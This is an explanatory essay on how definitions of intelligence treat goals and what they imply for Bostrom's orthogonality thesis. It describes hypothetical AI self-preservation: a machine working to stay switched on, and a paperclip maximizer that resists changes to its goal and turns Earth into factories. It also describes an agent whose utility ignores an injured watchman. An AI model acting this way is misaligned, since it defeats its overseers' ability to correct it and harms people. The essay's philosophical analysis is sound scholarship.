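# How definitions of intelligence and superintelligence treat goals

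## What a definition of intelligence can say about goals

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have no agreed definition of intelligence. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the computer scientist Pei Wang, cites a 2018 survey that found hundreds of definitions. They differ in what they measure, such as test scores, speed of learning or success at hard problems, and in how they treat goals. Some define a system as intelligent if it is good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. Others don't mention goals, and a few require an intelligent mind to be able to judge whether its goals are worth having.

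The disagreement over definitions matters because a well-known argument about superintelligence depends on how intelligence and goals are related. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. If great intelligence brought good goals with it, people could build a superintelligent machine without worrying much about its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it does not, a claim called the "orthogonality thesis".

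### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone wants to do for its own sake. People file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they do care about. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people value their own survival for its own sake, but a machine might place no value on surviving and still work hard to stay switched on because it cannot finish its job otherwise.

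Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent with "more or less" any final goal could "in principle" have more or less any level of intelligence. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, as on a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. Each point on the graph is a possible agent, and knowing an agent's position on one axis doesn't help to predict its position on the other.

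The words "more or less" in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motives. An agent may also need to connect its motives with its decision-making before it can properly "have" them, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reject the usual argument from the thesis to human extinction, but they also take the qualification to be about paradoxes of this sort and not about ethical limits. The thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence the goal they intended. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at instrumental reasoning,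 and much of the later dispute depends on that choice.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goal system, and it turns first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. It does any science or diplomacy only as a means to making more paperclips. The choice of paperclips is arbitrary, and in 2012 Bostrom added the examples of a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates decimals of pi forever.

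### The roles a definition can give to goals

A definition of intelligence can leave goals out. For example, the psychologist Edwin Boring held that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. This definition does not refer to what the test-taker wants. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) examines Boring's view at length.

More often, a definition takes goals as given. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research whom Wang quotes, required intelligent behaviour to be "appropriate to the ends of the system", whatever those ends might be. The psychologist Robert Sternberg similarly defined "successful intelligence" as the abilities a person needs for success in life, "however an individual defines it", within that person's social and cultural setting.

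The goal can also come from the task or the environment. Marvin Minsky's phrase "the ability to solve hard problems" fits this pattern if we assume that someone other than the solver poses the problems. Nils Nilsson's 2005 "employment test" is a clearer case. It measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably, so a machine can pass the bookkeeping part without having any interest in bookkeeping. In more mathematical versions, a numerical reward replaces the job, and the system does well by collecting as much of it as it can.

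Müller and Cannon hold that general intelligence includes the capacity to reflect on goals and possibly revise them through rational thought, as humans sometimes do. They contrast it with "instrumental intelligence", which is skill at finding means to a given goal without reflecting on the goal itself.

Finally, a definition can limit what the goals may be. This differs from requiring an agent to judge its goals, because an agent might think hard about an odd goal and keep it, whereas a limit excludes that goal regardless of how much thought went into it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the example of a person who greatly desires to count all the blades of grass in the world. Some philosophers would call that person irrational or mentally deficient. Economists, who generally work with a thinner notion of rationality, would check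 only that the person's preferences are properly ordered and that the actions follow from them. According to Chen, Sternberg has elsewhere tied all intelligent behaviour to biological adaptation. Taken strictly, that is also a limit, because making paperclips without end doesn't obviously contribute to anybody's adaptation.

The orthogonality thesis is more plausible under some definitions of intelligence than others. If a definition takes goals as given, no goal can count against an agent's intelligence, however silly it is. But some definitions include the ability to judge one's own goals. Under those, a mind that cannot question its goal of making paperclips is less intelligent for that reason, and some of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows look doubtful.

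### Whose goals count

Many definitions use some form of the phrase "ability to achieve goals", which has two readings. On the own-goal reading, an agent's intelligence depends on how well it achieves the goals it already has. For example, under Stuart Russell's rough definition, which Müller and Cannon quote, an entity's intelligence depends on how likely its actions are to achieve "what it wants", given what it has perceived. On the any-goal reading, intelligence depends on how well the agent does across many goals or rewards that somebody else sets. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled some 70 definitions into the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Its wording fits either reading, but the mathematics they attach to it specifies whose goals count.

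The own-goal and any-goal readings can give the same device very different scores. Suppose a device's only goal is to stay where it is, and all it can do is sit on the floor. On the own-goal reading, it succeeds completely and scores higher than any person who has failed to get something they wanted. On the any-goal reading, it scores close to zero, because sitting on the floor achieves almost no other goal.

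The device may not really want anything, but it is easy to describe it as if it does. In Philosophy Now, looking back on his career, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the "intentional stance", the strategy of interpreting an object as an agent with beliefs and desires. One of his examples is a thermostat that "wants" to maintain a certain temperature. A definition of intelligence based on wanting therefore needs either a stricter account of wanting or some other way to avoid classifying the thermostat as highly intelligent.

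The sea squirt is rather like the device. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom uses it to illustrate that an agent might prefer to have less intelligence if intelligence is a burden to it. If staying on the rock counts as the sea squirt's goal, it achieves that goal just as well after digesting part of its brain as before. Bostrom therefore cannot mean only success at one's own goals by intelligence, because by that measure the sea squirt would have lost none.

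The own-goal reading can be improved by requiring success in many different surroundings. Staying put is easy in an empty room but hard in a flood or in a building about to be demolished, so a device that managed it everywhere would have to be fairly intelligent. Bostrom makes a related point about an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could keep acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck its count, as long as doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about. But requiring success in more surroundings does not provide a common scale for agents with different goals. A chess program that wins every game has fully achieved its goal, while a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always fall short.

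The any-goal reading provides a common scale, but it is hard to test a system on a goal it doesn't have. An examiner who wanted to test a paperclip maximizer on writing sonnets could offer it paperclips, but the result would depend partly on whether it considered the offer worth the effort. The examiner could instead replace the paperclip goal with a sonnet goal, assuming that the ability stays the same when the goal changes. That assumption is a large part of the orthogonality thesis.

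### How to assess a definition

The usual method for comparing definitions of this sort comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 faced similar confusion over the word "probability". His method, which he called explication, replaces an inexact concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, no explicatum is the correct one, and several can coexist for different purposes. One can ask only whether a proposal is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of the word "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto, kept the other eight planets and made the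 word much clearer.

Carnap named four requirements:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Considerable differences are acceptable, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish.
- Exactness: the rules for using the concept are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the concept helps in stating many general laws or theorems.
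- Simplicity: the concept is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Wang applies all four criteria to intelligence. Similarity requires that a definition fit normal human beings, not rule out non-human intelligence from the start, and not be so broad that a list-sorting program counts as intelligent. Exactness rules out defining intelligence through words such as "mind", "wisdom" or "consciousness" unless one defines those first, which is no easier. He judges fruitfulness by how well a definition guides someone trying to build an intelligent system.

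Chen, who aims to compare humans with machines, gives the time someone needs to run 100 metres as an example of a measure that lacks similarity, since it is exact and simple to measure but has nothing to do with what people mean by intelligence. Exactness fails when a word means different things for humans and machines, as "memory" does, because one can add more of it to a computer. For fruitfulness, Chen checks whether researchers can carry out the test at reasonable cost and whether the results match performance outside it. IQ scores do well on cost, but they are a bad guide to how machines perform outside the test because engineers can train a system on the tests themselves.

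The four requirements can conflict. Wang compares the final choice to a weighted sum, with weights that each researcher sets subjectively, so strength in one requirement can make up for weakness in another. Chen rejects any definition with a significant deficiency in even one. This difference matters when comparing definitions that treat goals differently. A definition that includes judging one's goals may be closer to the everyday idea of an intelligent person, while one that takes goals as given is easier to make exact, and Carnap does not say how to weigh closeness against exactness.

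Carnap concluded that people arguing about probability had been trying to make two different concepts exact, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the frequency of an event in the long run. Müller and Cannon similarly object that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in the other.

The other point is Peter Strawson's objection that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Suppose somebody wonders whether a truly intelligent being would see that paperclips are not worth a planet. A reply that begins by defining intelligence as skill in finding means is open to this objection. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and go away once the language is precise. That is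 plausible for some puzzles but less plausible here, because one can drop the word "intelligent" and ask whether a being that understood as much as possible would still want the paperclips.

### Four test systems

Similarity is easiest to check on cases, and four imagined systems will serve for all the definitions.

The imagined chess program beats every human player and does nothing else. Bostrom argued in 2003 that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was not a superintelligence, because it was smart in only one narrow domain and was not vastly superior to the best humans even there. The imagined program is vastly superior at chess, so only the objection about narrowness applies to it. Like the actual chess programs Müller and Cannon describe, it has no knowledge of the rest of the world, or even of what the pieces look like.

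The aimless predictor receives a record of events of any kind and gives accurate probabilities for what comes next. It does not act on its predictions or prefer any outcome over another.

The third system is a version of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer that surpasses the best humans at science, engineering, planning and persuasion. It understands how people come to doubt their goals and can predict when they will, but its own final goal never changes.

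The reviser equals the maximizer in all of these abilities and may have started with the same goal. Unlike the maximizer, it asks whether its final goals are worth having and changes them when it concludes that they are not. Bostrom's work gives a reason to find this puzzling, since an agent that wants X will normally see that coming to want Y instead would make X less likely, and so will refuse to change. He allows exceptions, for instance where an agent changes a goal to win the trust of trading partners, or where it already has a final goal about what its goals should be. The reviser is not bargaining with anyone, so either it has a final goal about its goals, such as a wish to have only goals that survive scrutiny, or reasons can change its goals in a way that Bostrom's model leaves out. Müller and Cannon think humans show that this is possible, since a person brought up to maximize paperclips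 could think it over and stop.

Definitions can be compared by how they rank the four systems. The chess program's rank depends on how much breadth counts, and the predictor's on whether a system needs goals at all. The comparison between the maximizer and the reviser matters most for the orthogonality thesis. Critics of the thesis get no support from a definition that ranks these two equally, and some from one that ranks the reviser higher. Even the higher ranking does not yet refute the thesis, because the reviser might think through its goals and settle on paperclips.

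## Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter 2007) was, to the knowledge of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the largest collection of its kind. It lists 71 definitions, including their own, in three groups. Eighteen come from collective bodies, mostly dictionaries and encyclopedias, but also the American Psychological Association and a statement signed by 52 experts. Another 35 come from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The collection has no group for philosophers, and some of the quotations are second-hand. It still matters for the orthogonality thesis because Legg and Hutter used it to build a well-known goal-relative definition, meaning one that measures intelligence by success in reaching goals without specifying which goals.

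### How many of the definitions mention goals

The count below is this report's own. A definition counts as mentioning goals or success if it contains a word for either, such as "goal", "objective", "end", "purposefully" or "successful". It counts as mentioning adaptation or learning if it contains any form of "adapt", "adjust", "learn" or "acquire", or refers to profiting from experience or getting better over time. It counts as requiring judgement about ends only if it requires an intelligent system to be able to assess whether its goals are worth having. A definition can count in several columns, but a reference to solving problems doesn't count in any.

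| Group | Definitions | Mention goals or success | Mention adaptation or learning | Require judgement about ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective bodies | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Psychologists | 35 | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 71 | 17 | 38 | 0 |

Six definitions mention both goals and learning, and 22 mention neither. A looser rule would change some of these numbers, since "doing well at a broad range of tasks", from the AI researcher Hassan Masum, and "survival and advancement within a particular culture", from the psychologist Anne Anastasi, could both count as success. But the groups would still differ a lot. Every dictionary and collective statement mentions learning or adaptation and none mentions goals, while most of the AI researchers mention goals. One likely reason is that people who define human intelligence can assume that humans have goals, whereas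 an engineer has to give a machine its goals.

The AI researchers' definitions treat goals differently. Ben Goertzel's definition is "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". Because it requires complex goals, a device whose only goal is to stay on the floor would not count as intelligent, however reliably it stayed there. James Albus defines success as reaching subgoals that support "the system's ultimate goal". This is close to Bostrom's distinction between instrumental and final goals, and it clearly fits the own-goal reading. Hideyuki Nakashima doesn't mention goals. He calls intelligence the ability to "process information properly in a complex environment", and adds that the system acquires the criteria for "properly" by processing information, rather than being given them in advance.

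### Judgement, good sense and social value

Five of the 71 definitions use the word "judgement", but none of them applies it to goals. The psychologist Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, considered judgement fundamental to intelligence and also called it "good sense, practical sense, initiative". People wouldn't usually say that someone who devoted their life to making paperclips had good sense, so Binet's description gives some support to the view that intelligence includes wisdom about ends. However, he also equates judgement with adapting oneself to circumstances, and his test used tasks such as counting coins and naming parts of the body, which don't require an opinion about what is worth doing.

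The Cambridge dictionary's definition includes the ability to "make judgments or have opinions that are based on reason". This covers judgments about goals only if reason can show that a goal is worth having. A supporter of the orthogonality thesis could accept the definition and still deny that reason can show this.

Nakashima's definition comes closer to the reviser, the imagined system that asks whether its final goals are worth having, because his system forms its own standards. But those standards don't have to be good. A machine could process a great deal of information and end up with the number of paperclips as its standard. David Poole and his co-authors want an intelligent agent to be "flexible to changing environments and changing goals". This most naturally means that the agent copes when its goals change, and it doesn't require the agent to decide when those goals should change.

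A few of the psychologists restrict which activities can show intelligence. George Stoddard lists seven characteristics of such activities, including "social value", and Howard Gardner requires problem-solving or products that people value in at least one cultural setting. Making paperclips without end would fail Stoddard's requirement. The paperclip maximizer might meet Gardner's, because many cultures value engineering and science like its own, even though they don't value its final goal.

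Cyril Burt's definition, by contrast, separates intelligence from motivation more than any other in the collection. He calls intelligence "a quality that is intellectual and not emotional or moral", and says that testers try to rule out the effects of a child's zeal and interest. On this view, a test should measure how able a child is separately from what the child cares about, which is very close to treating intelligence and motivation as independent variables.

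### From 71 definitions to one

Legg and Hutter doubt that any definition is objectively the correct one, but they think some are more concise, precise and general than others. They looked for features that kept recurring and settled on three:

- Intelligence is a property of an individual agent as it interacts with its environment.
- It has to do with how well the agent does when measured against some goal.
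- It depends on how well the agent can adapt to different objectives and environments.

Together these gave them their own definition, in which intelligence measures how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

This definition includes the word "goals", although fewer than a quarter of the 71 definitions mention goals or success. It leaves out "learn", although more than half mention learning or adaptation. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, an earlier paper by Legg and Hutter, gives their reasoning. Experts typically relate intelligence to succeeding in an environment, and success implies an objective, which the paper calls the goal. The emphasis on learning and flexibility implies that the agent does not fully know its environment beforehand, so intelligence must be the ability to deal with many possibilities, not just a few specific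 situations.

Success does imply a goal, and the American Psychological Association's phrase about adapting "effectively" also implies some standard of what is effective. The case for goals is weaker with a definition such as Wordsmyth's "capacity to learn, reason, and understand", because the aimless predictor learns which events follow which without pursuing anything. Legg and Hutter chose one way of summarising the list, and it favours how AI researchers talk about intelligence.

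Legg and Hutter consider learning, adaptation and understanding implicit in their definition, because an agent needs them to succeed in a wide range of environments. The same reasoning covers most of what the psychologists list, including memory, imagination and reasoning. It does not cover Stoddard's social value, since an agent can achieve many goals that have none. It also does not cover efficient use of resources, since an agent can achieve its goals wastefully. Ray Kurzweil's definition requires optimal use of limited resources, and Wang's is based on working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

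Reflection on final goals is not implicit either. Asking whether an instrumental goal is worth pursuing often helps an agent, because dropping a useless one leaves more time for the final goal. Asking whether the final goal is itself worth having doesn't usually help to achieve it. Legg and Hutter dropped Stoddard's and Gardner's limits, and the suggestive words "judgement" and "good sense". They did not drop a requirement to choose goals well, because no definition in their collection had one.

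Legg and Hutter leave the choice of goals open because they want a definition that covers all kinds of systems. In a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter 2007), they write that it "should not be limited to any particular set of senses, environments or goals". Picking one goal for every system can also give odd results. If survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, they point out, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They also discuss a practical problem with testing animals. Experimenters cannot explain the goal to an animal, so they guide it with rewards such as food. They then find it hard to tell an animal that cannot solve the task from one that has not worked out what the task is. Legg and Hutter accept this difficulty and use rewards in their formal measure too.

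Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, still describe a widely accepted definition as hard to achieve, for humans and machines alike. But later definitions often combine the same elements. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (2020) suggests defining intelligence in terms of learning and using techniques that solve problems and reach goals, and adds the words "appropriate to the context". The grammar leaves it unclear whether the techniques or the goals have to be appropriate. If it is the goals, turning the Earth into paperclip factories would be a failure of intelligence. Stanford HAI then gives the example of a fully pre-programmed factory robot, which it calls flexible, accurate and consistent but not intelligent. This example suggests that the definition emphasizes learning.

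### McCarthy's definition and Sutton's defence of goals

The collection includes a definition by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence in varying kinds and degrees. Asked whether there is a solid definition that doesn't depend on relating intelligence to human intelligence, he answers "Not yet", because nobody can say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

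The phrase "computational part" implies that the device that only sits on the floor has no intelligence. The device always succeeds, but computation contributes nothing to its success. Strength, money and luck presumably don't count as intelligence either, although they also help people achieve their goals.

McCarthy takes the goals as given. In a draft note, *Defining intelligence* (McCarthy 1983), he describes an intelligent entity as good at deciding what to do in a situation, assuming that it "has" "goals". The quotation marks are his and indicate terms he leaves undefined. He lists understanding its situation well as a separate requirement. He writes that successful action may demonstrate understanding but isn't identical with it.

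The best-known defender of McCarthy's definition is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Sutton's essay *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016) argues that having a goal is a relationship between a system and an observer, which he compares to Dennett's "stance". A system has a goal for an observer if it is more useful for that observer to understand the system through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature constant to a homeowner, but not to a repairman, who has to know how it works inside. Sutton calls the thermostat a goal-achiever because he thinks intelligence comes in degrees and varieties, and he says that anyone looking for "true intelligence" will be disappointed.

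According to mkschleg's reading notes, *sutton2020john*, Sutton made the same case in a 2020 commentary on Wang's definition, which doesn't mention goals. Another reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a smaller change, in which success at tasks could play "a slightly larger role". This would bring the definition closer to how people describe animals and human experts.

Sutton put the point more strongly in 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for the podcast episode *Richard Sutton*. "For me, having a goal is the essence of intelligence", he said, and a system without goals is "just a behaving system". He was criticizing large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, or piece of text. Patel answered that predicting the next token is their goal. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because the predictions don't affect the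 world or which tokens arrive.

Sutton's main argument is that learning requires a goal. Without one, he says, no action is better than another, so a system can't tell whether it did the right thing and has nothing to learn from. That is persuasive for actions but not for predictions. Sutton says in the interview that someone who predicts what will happen can then see what happens, and he calls this "ground truth". He thinks language models don't get it because they predict what a person would say, not what the world will do. The aimless predictor does predict what the world will do, so it can correct its errors without preferring any outcome.

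Sutton's 2016 account also makes it hard to say that a predictor has no goal. Most users would find it more useful to think of the aimless predictor as something that gets probabilities right than to study its mechanism, so by that test it has the goal of accuracy. To exclude it, Sutton would have to add that a goal must involve changing something outside the system. McCarthy's words "in the world" suggest this condition, but Sutton's shortened 2016 version of the definition omits them. Sutton also sometimes credits systems without goals with some intelligence. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

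Readers of a LessWrong post about the Patel interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, raised two more objections. One is that bacteria have goals, such as finding food and avoiding hazards, but aren't intelligent. Sutton can answer that they are intelligent to a very small degree. The other is that the goals in McCarthy's definition need not be the agent's own: "An intelligent servant is quite conceivable." A servant does want at least to do what the employer asks, but the objection shows that McCarthy's wording, like Legg and Hutter's, fits the any-goal reading as well as the own-goal reading.

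Even if Sutton is right that intelligence requires goals, his claim doesn't support critics of the orthogonality thesis, because he doesn't require the goals to be good. When Patel asked what the reward function of a general learning agent would be, Sutton replied that it is "arbitrary". The reward could be winning for a chess player or getting nuts for a squirrel. He would add a reward for understanding one's environment better, but a paperclip maximizer could have that reward too.

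### The verbal definition and the four test systems

Legg and Hutter's verbal definition ranks the chess program low. The program achieves its goal whenever it plays, but only in one kind of environment. McCarthy's definition is more favorable to the program because it doesn't require success in a wide range of environments, and he was willing to call programs with a few well-understood mechanisms "somewhat intelligent".

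The aimless predictor has no goals, so it has no score on the own-goal reading. On the any-goal reading, its score depends on the goals an examiner sets. It would score very high for forecasting the weather but not for making tea. Legg and Hutter include prediction algorithms among the systems whose intelligence they would like to measure, so they presumably don't want to exclude it.

The maximizer and the reviser tie on the any-goal reading, because they have the same abilities and the examiner supplies the goals. The own-goal reading is more complicated because the reviser's goals can change. Suppose it starts out making paperclips and later gives them up for medical research. It does worse than the maximizer if both are measured by the number of paperclips, so its reflection makes it look less intelligent. If each agent were instead measured by whatever goal it has at the time, an agent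 could get a perfect score by dropping every difficult goal and deciding that it wants things to stay as they are. Preventing this would require a way to distinguish good changes of goal from bad ones, which Legg and Hutter's definition lacks.

Sutton favours an older idea that also doesn't make this distinction. In a 2001 note, he borrows William James's comparison of an air bubble and a frog, both rising through water beneath an upturned jar. The bubble stays trapped, while the frog keeps trying things until it finds a way round. Sutton concludes that the essence of purpose is "the varying of means to achieve fixed ends". The maximizer does this as well as anything could. The reviser does it too, but under this definition, changing its ends does not count in its favour.

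## The rational agent in AI textbooks

Many students of AI first meet the idea of choosing means to reach a fixed end in the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2021). Russell and Norvig note that some researchers judge a machine's intelligence by how closely it resembles a human, while others prefer an abstract definition, rationality, which loosely means doing the "right thing". Russell and Norvig build their book around rationality and add that the right thing depends on the objective people give the machine.

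### The performance measure

In the textbook's sense, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A rational agent chooses the action it can expect to maximize its performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designer built in. The performance measure is a rule for scoring what happens in the environment.

Russell and Norvig's main example is a robotic vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If it gets one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, it is rational, because no other agent with the same sensors and knowledge can expect to do better. If it also loses a point every time it moves, the same machine is irrational, because it keeps moving between the squares and losing points after both are clean.

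The word "expect" also matters, because it means an action is judged by its expected result rather than its actual one. Russell and Norvig describe a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and dies when a cargo door falls off a passing airliner. He was unlucky but not irrational. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking is irrational even if no truck comes, because looking first would have improved the expected result.

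Russell and Norvig measure a human's success from the person's own point of view, which is something like the own-goal reading. Machines, they write, "do not have desires and preferences of their own", so the measure of a machine's success is at first in the mind of its designer or users.

Keeping the performance measure outside the agent stops the agent from getting a perfect score by giving up its difficult goals. *Intelligent Agents*, the corresponding chapter in an earlier edition, compares this to the "sour grapes" of people who decide they never wanted a Nobel Prize after failing to get one. The measure must therefore score the state of the environment, not the agent's opinion of itself. Russell and Norvig also require a learning agent's performance standard to be fixed, so that the agent cannot adjust it to suit its own behaviour.

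When an agent is judged by a fixed performance measure, having good reasons to change its goals does not make it more rational. An agent that gives up making paperclips for medical research becomes more rational if the designer's measure is medical progress, and less rational if the measure is the number of paperclips made.

Rationality in this sense also does not measure how intelligent an agent is. It depends on which actions are available, so a device that can only sit on the floor is perfectly rational because it has no better action. The imagined chess program comes very close to rationality at chess, and the definition does not penalize it for being useless elsewhere. Comparing agents by breadth requires adding a range of environments, as Legg and Hutter do. Russell and Norvig similarly suggest, for practical purposes, testing a taxi-driving program in many kinds of simulated traffic,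 lighting and weather and averaging the results.

### Utility functions and the expected-utility formula

A performance measure is outside the agent, whereas a goal or utility function can be part of the agent. A goal divides outcomes into those that achieve it and those that do not. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so the agent can weigh a quick but risky route against a slow, safe one. Russell and Norvig call an agent's utility function "an internalization of the performance measure". An agent that maximizes its utility is rational by the performance measure as long as its utility function agrees with that measure.

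A machine can be irrational when judged by what its programmers wanted but rational when judged by its own utility function. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is an extreme example. Its irrationality by the first standard gives a critic of the orthogonality thesis little support, because the same machine would be rational by that standard if its programmers had wanted only paperclips.

An agent can also be rational with no utility function inside it. In his lecture slides, Bruda (2023) gives the example of a lookup table for perfect noughts and crosses, which lists the right move for every position and represents no preferences at all. The method does not scale: Russell and Norvig put the table for chess at 10^150 entries or more, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent with an explicit utility function can instead work out its choice from a formula:

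EU(a) = Σ P(s | a, e) × U(s)

Here a is an action, e is the agent's evidence, and s is a possible outcome. P(s | a, e) is the probability of that outcome given the evidence if the agent takes the action, and U(s) is that outcome's utility. The agent multiplies probability by utility for each outcome and adds up the results (the Σ). It does this for every available action and chooses the one with the highest total.

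For example, suppose two agents each control a paperclip factory and must decide whether to run it overnight. Both believe there is a 90% chance that the factory will make 1,000 paperclips and a 10% chance of a fire, which would destroy the paperclips and injure the night watchman. Agent A's utility is the number of paperclips. Agent B's utility is the same, minus 20,000 if the watchman is injured.

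| | No fire (90%) | Fire (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A runs the factory | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |
| Agent B runs the factory | 1,000 | −20,000 | −1,100 |
| Either agent switches it off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agent A runs the factory and Agent B switches it off. Each is rational by its own utility function and would be irrational if it copied the other. They agree on the facts, including that the watchman may get hurt, but Agent A's utility function gives his injury no weight, and no evidence about the risk could give it a reason to care about him. Evidence can still change what Agent B does. If an inspection cut the risk of fire to 1%, Agent B's expected utility from running the factory would rise to 790, and it would run the factory too.

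Agents do not always have the probabilities that the formula requires. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an account of intelligence that starts with a weaker test. An action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. They say that knowingly choosing a dominated action would be unintelligent, and that there is usually no single best choice among the remaining actions. The result of this test also depends on the agent's goals. For Agent A, switching off is dominated, because running the factory is better if there is no fire and no worse if there is one. For Agent B, neither action is dominated. Dominitz and Manski assume that the function that scores outcomes is specified in advance, so on their account too, sparing the watchman is unintelligent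 for Agent A but sensible for Agent B.

### Whether any preferences are irrational

Russell and Song ask "Where do utilities come from?" in *Rational Decisions*, a set of slides for a Berkeley course. The usual answer is that they come from the agent's preferences. Frank Ramsey in 1931, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain constraints, some utility function represents them.

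Bruda illustrates one constraint with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has C, it will pay a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again and is three cents poorer. The constraint rules out circular preferences, but not any particular goal. Agent A always prefers more paperclips to fewer, so nobody can exploit it in this way.

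David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a rational agent as one that obeys six such axioms, and leaves readers to decide whether this matches their intuitive idea of rationality. Many people would say it doesn't, because someone who cared only about paperclips could obey all six. The section *Preferences and Utility* in an earlier edition describes outcomes as "whatever the agent has preferences over", and adds that if an agent prefers no outcome to any other, what the agent does doesn't matter.

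That last remark doesn't fit the aimless predictor well. The predictor is extremely good at something, but it prefers nothing, so no behaviour would be a mistake by its own standards. Russell and Norvig could rate it highly by making accuracy its performance measure and counting each forecast as an action. On its own, though, it would illustrate their view that rational thought isn't enough for intelligent behaviour.

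### What "appropriate" means

Other textbook definitions sound less neutral about goals. In the version Legg and Hutter collected, Poole and his co-authors say that an intelligent agent does what is "appropriate for its circumstances and its goal". Nils Nilsson, in his history of AI, describes intelligence as the quality that enables an entity to function "appropriately and with foresight" in its environment. In everyday speech "appropriate" implies approval, so these definitions could be read as excluding an agent that turns a city into paperclips.

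In Poole's definition, "appropriate" describes how well an action serves a goal that is taken as given. Poisoning a rival may be appropriate to the goal of inheriting a fortune, and saying so does not imply approval of the poisoning or the goal. Poole's reference to circumstances does not add a moral standard either, if "circumstances" means the facts that determine which actions will work. Albus removes the ambiguity in "appropriate" by defining an appropriate action as one that raises the probability of success.

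Nilsson's wording is more open because he does not say what the functioning has to be appropriate to. A critic of the orthogonality thesis could read a standard for goals into it. The critic would have to rely on the word "appropriately" rather than "foresight", since the maximizer plans further ahead than any human, and Nilsson does not say which goals would be inappropriate. His employment test, which measures only whether machines do ordinary jobs acceptably, suggests that he had competence in mind. Russell and Norvig use "acting appropriately" in a morally neutral sense, to mean making reasonable choices when there is no time for all the calculations. Their phrase "the right thing" sounds more moral than anything in Poole or Nilsson, but they explain that the objective determines what is right.

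So "appropriate" probably does not introduce a standard for goals in these definitions. If it did, the definitions would be incomplete, because no one could apply them without a stated standard.

### Simon on means and ends

Russell and Norvig trace the idea behind their definition to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate "not about ends, but about means". A doctor, for example, takes the goal of healing as given and works backwards to a first step within reach. They say Newell and Simon implemented this procedure some 2,300 years later in a program called the General Problem Solver.

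Simon also defended a philosophical version of the view. In his 1983 book *Reason in Human Affairs*, he argued that reason is instrumental, meaning it can help people reach their goals but can't determine what those goals should be. He compared it to a hired gun, which can serve good goals or bad ones. He reasoned that every conclusion needs premises, and no accepted rule of inference leads from premises that only describe the world to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. At least one premise must therefore already contain an "ought", which reasoning alone can't supply.

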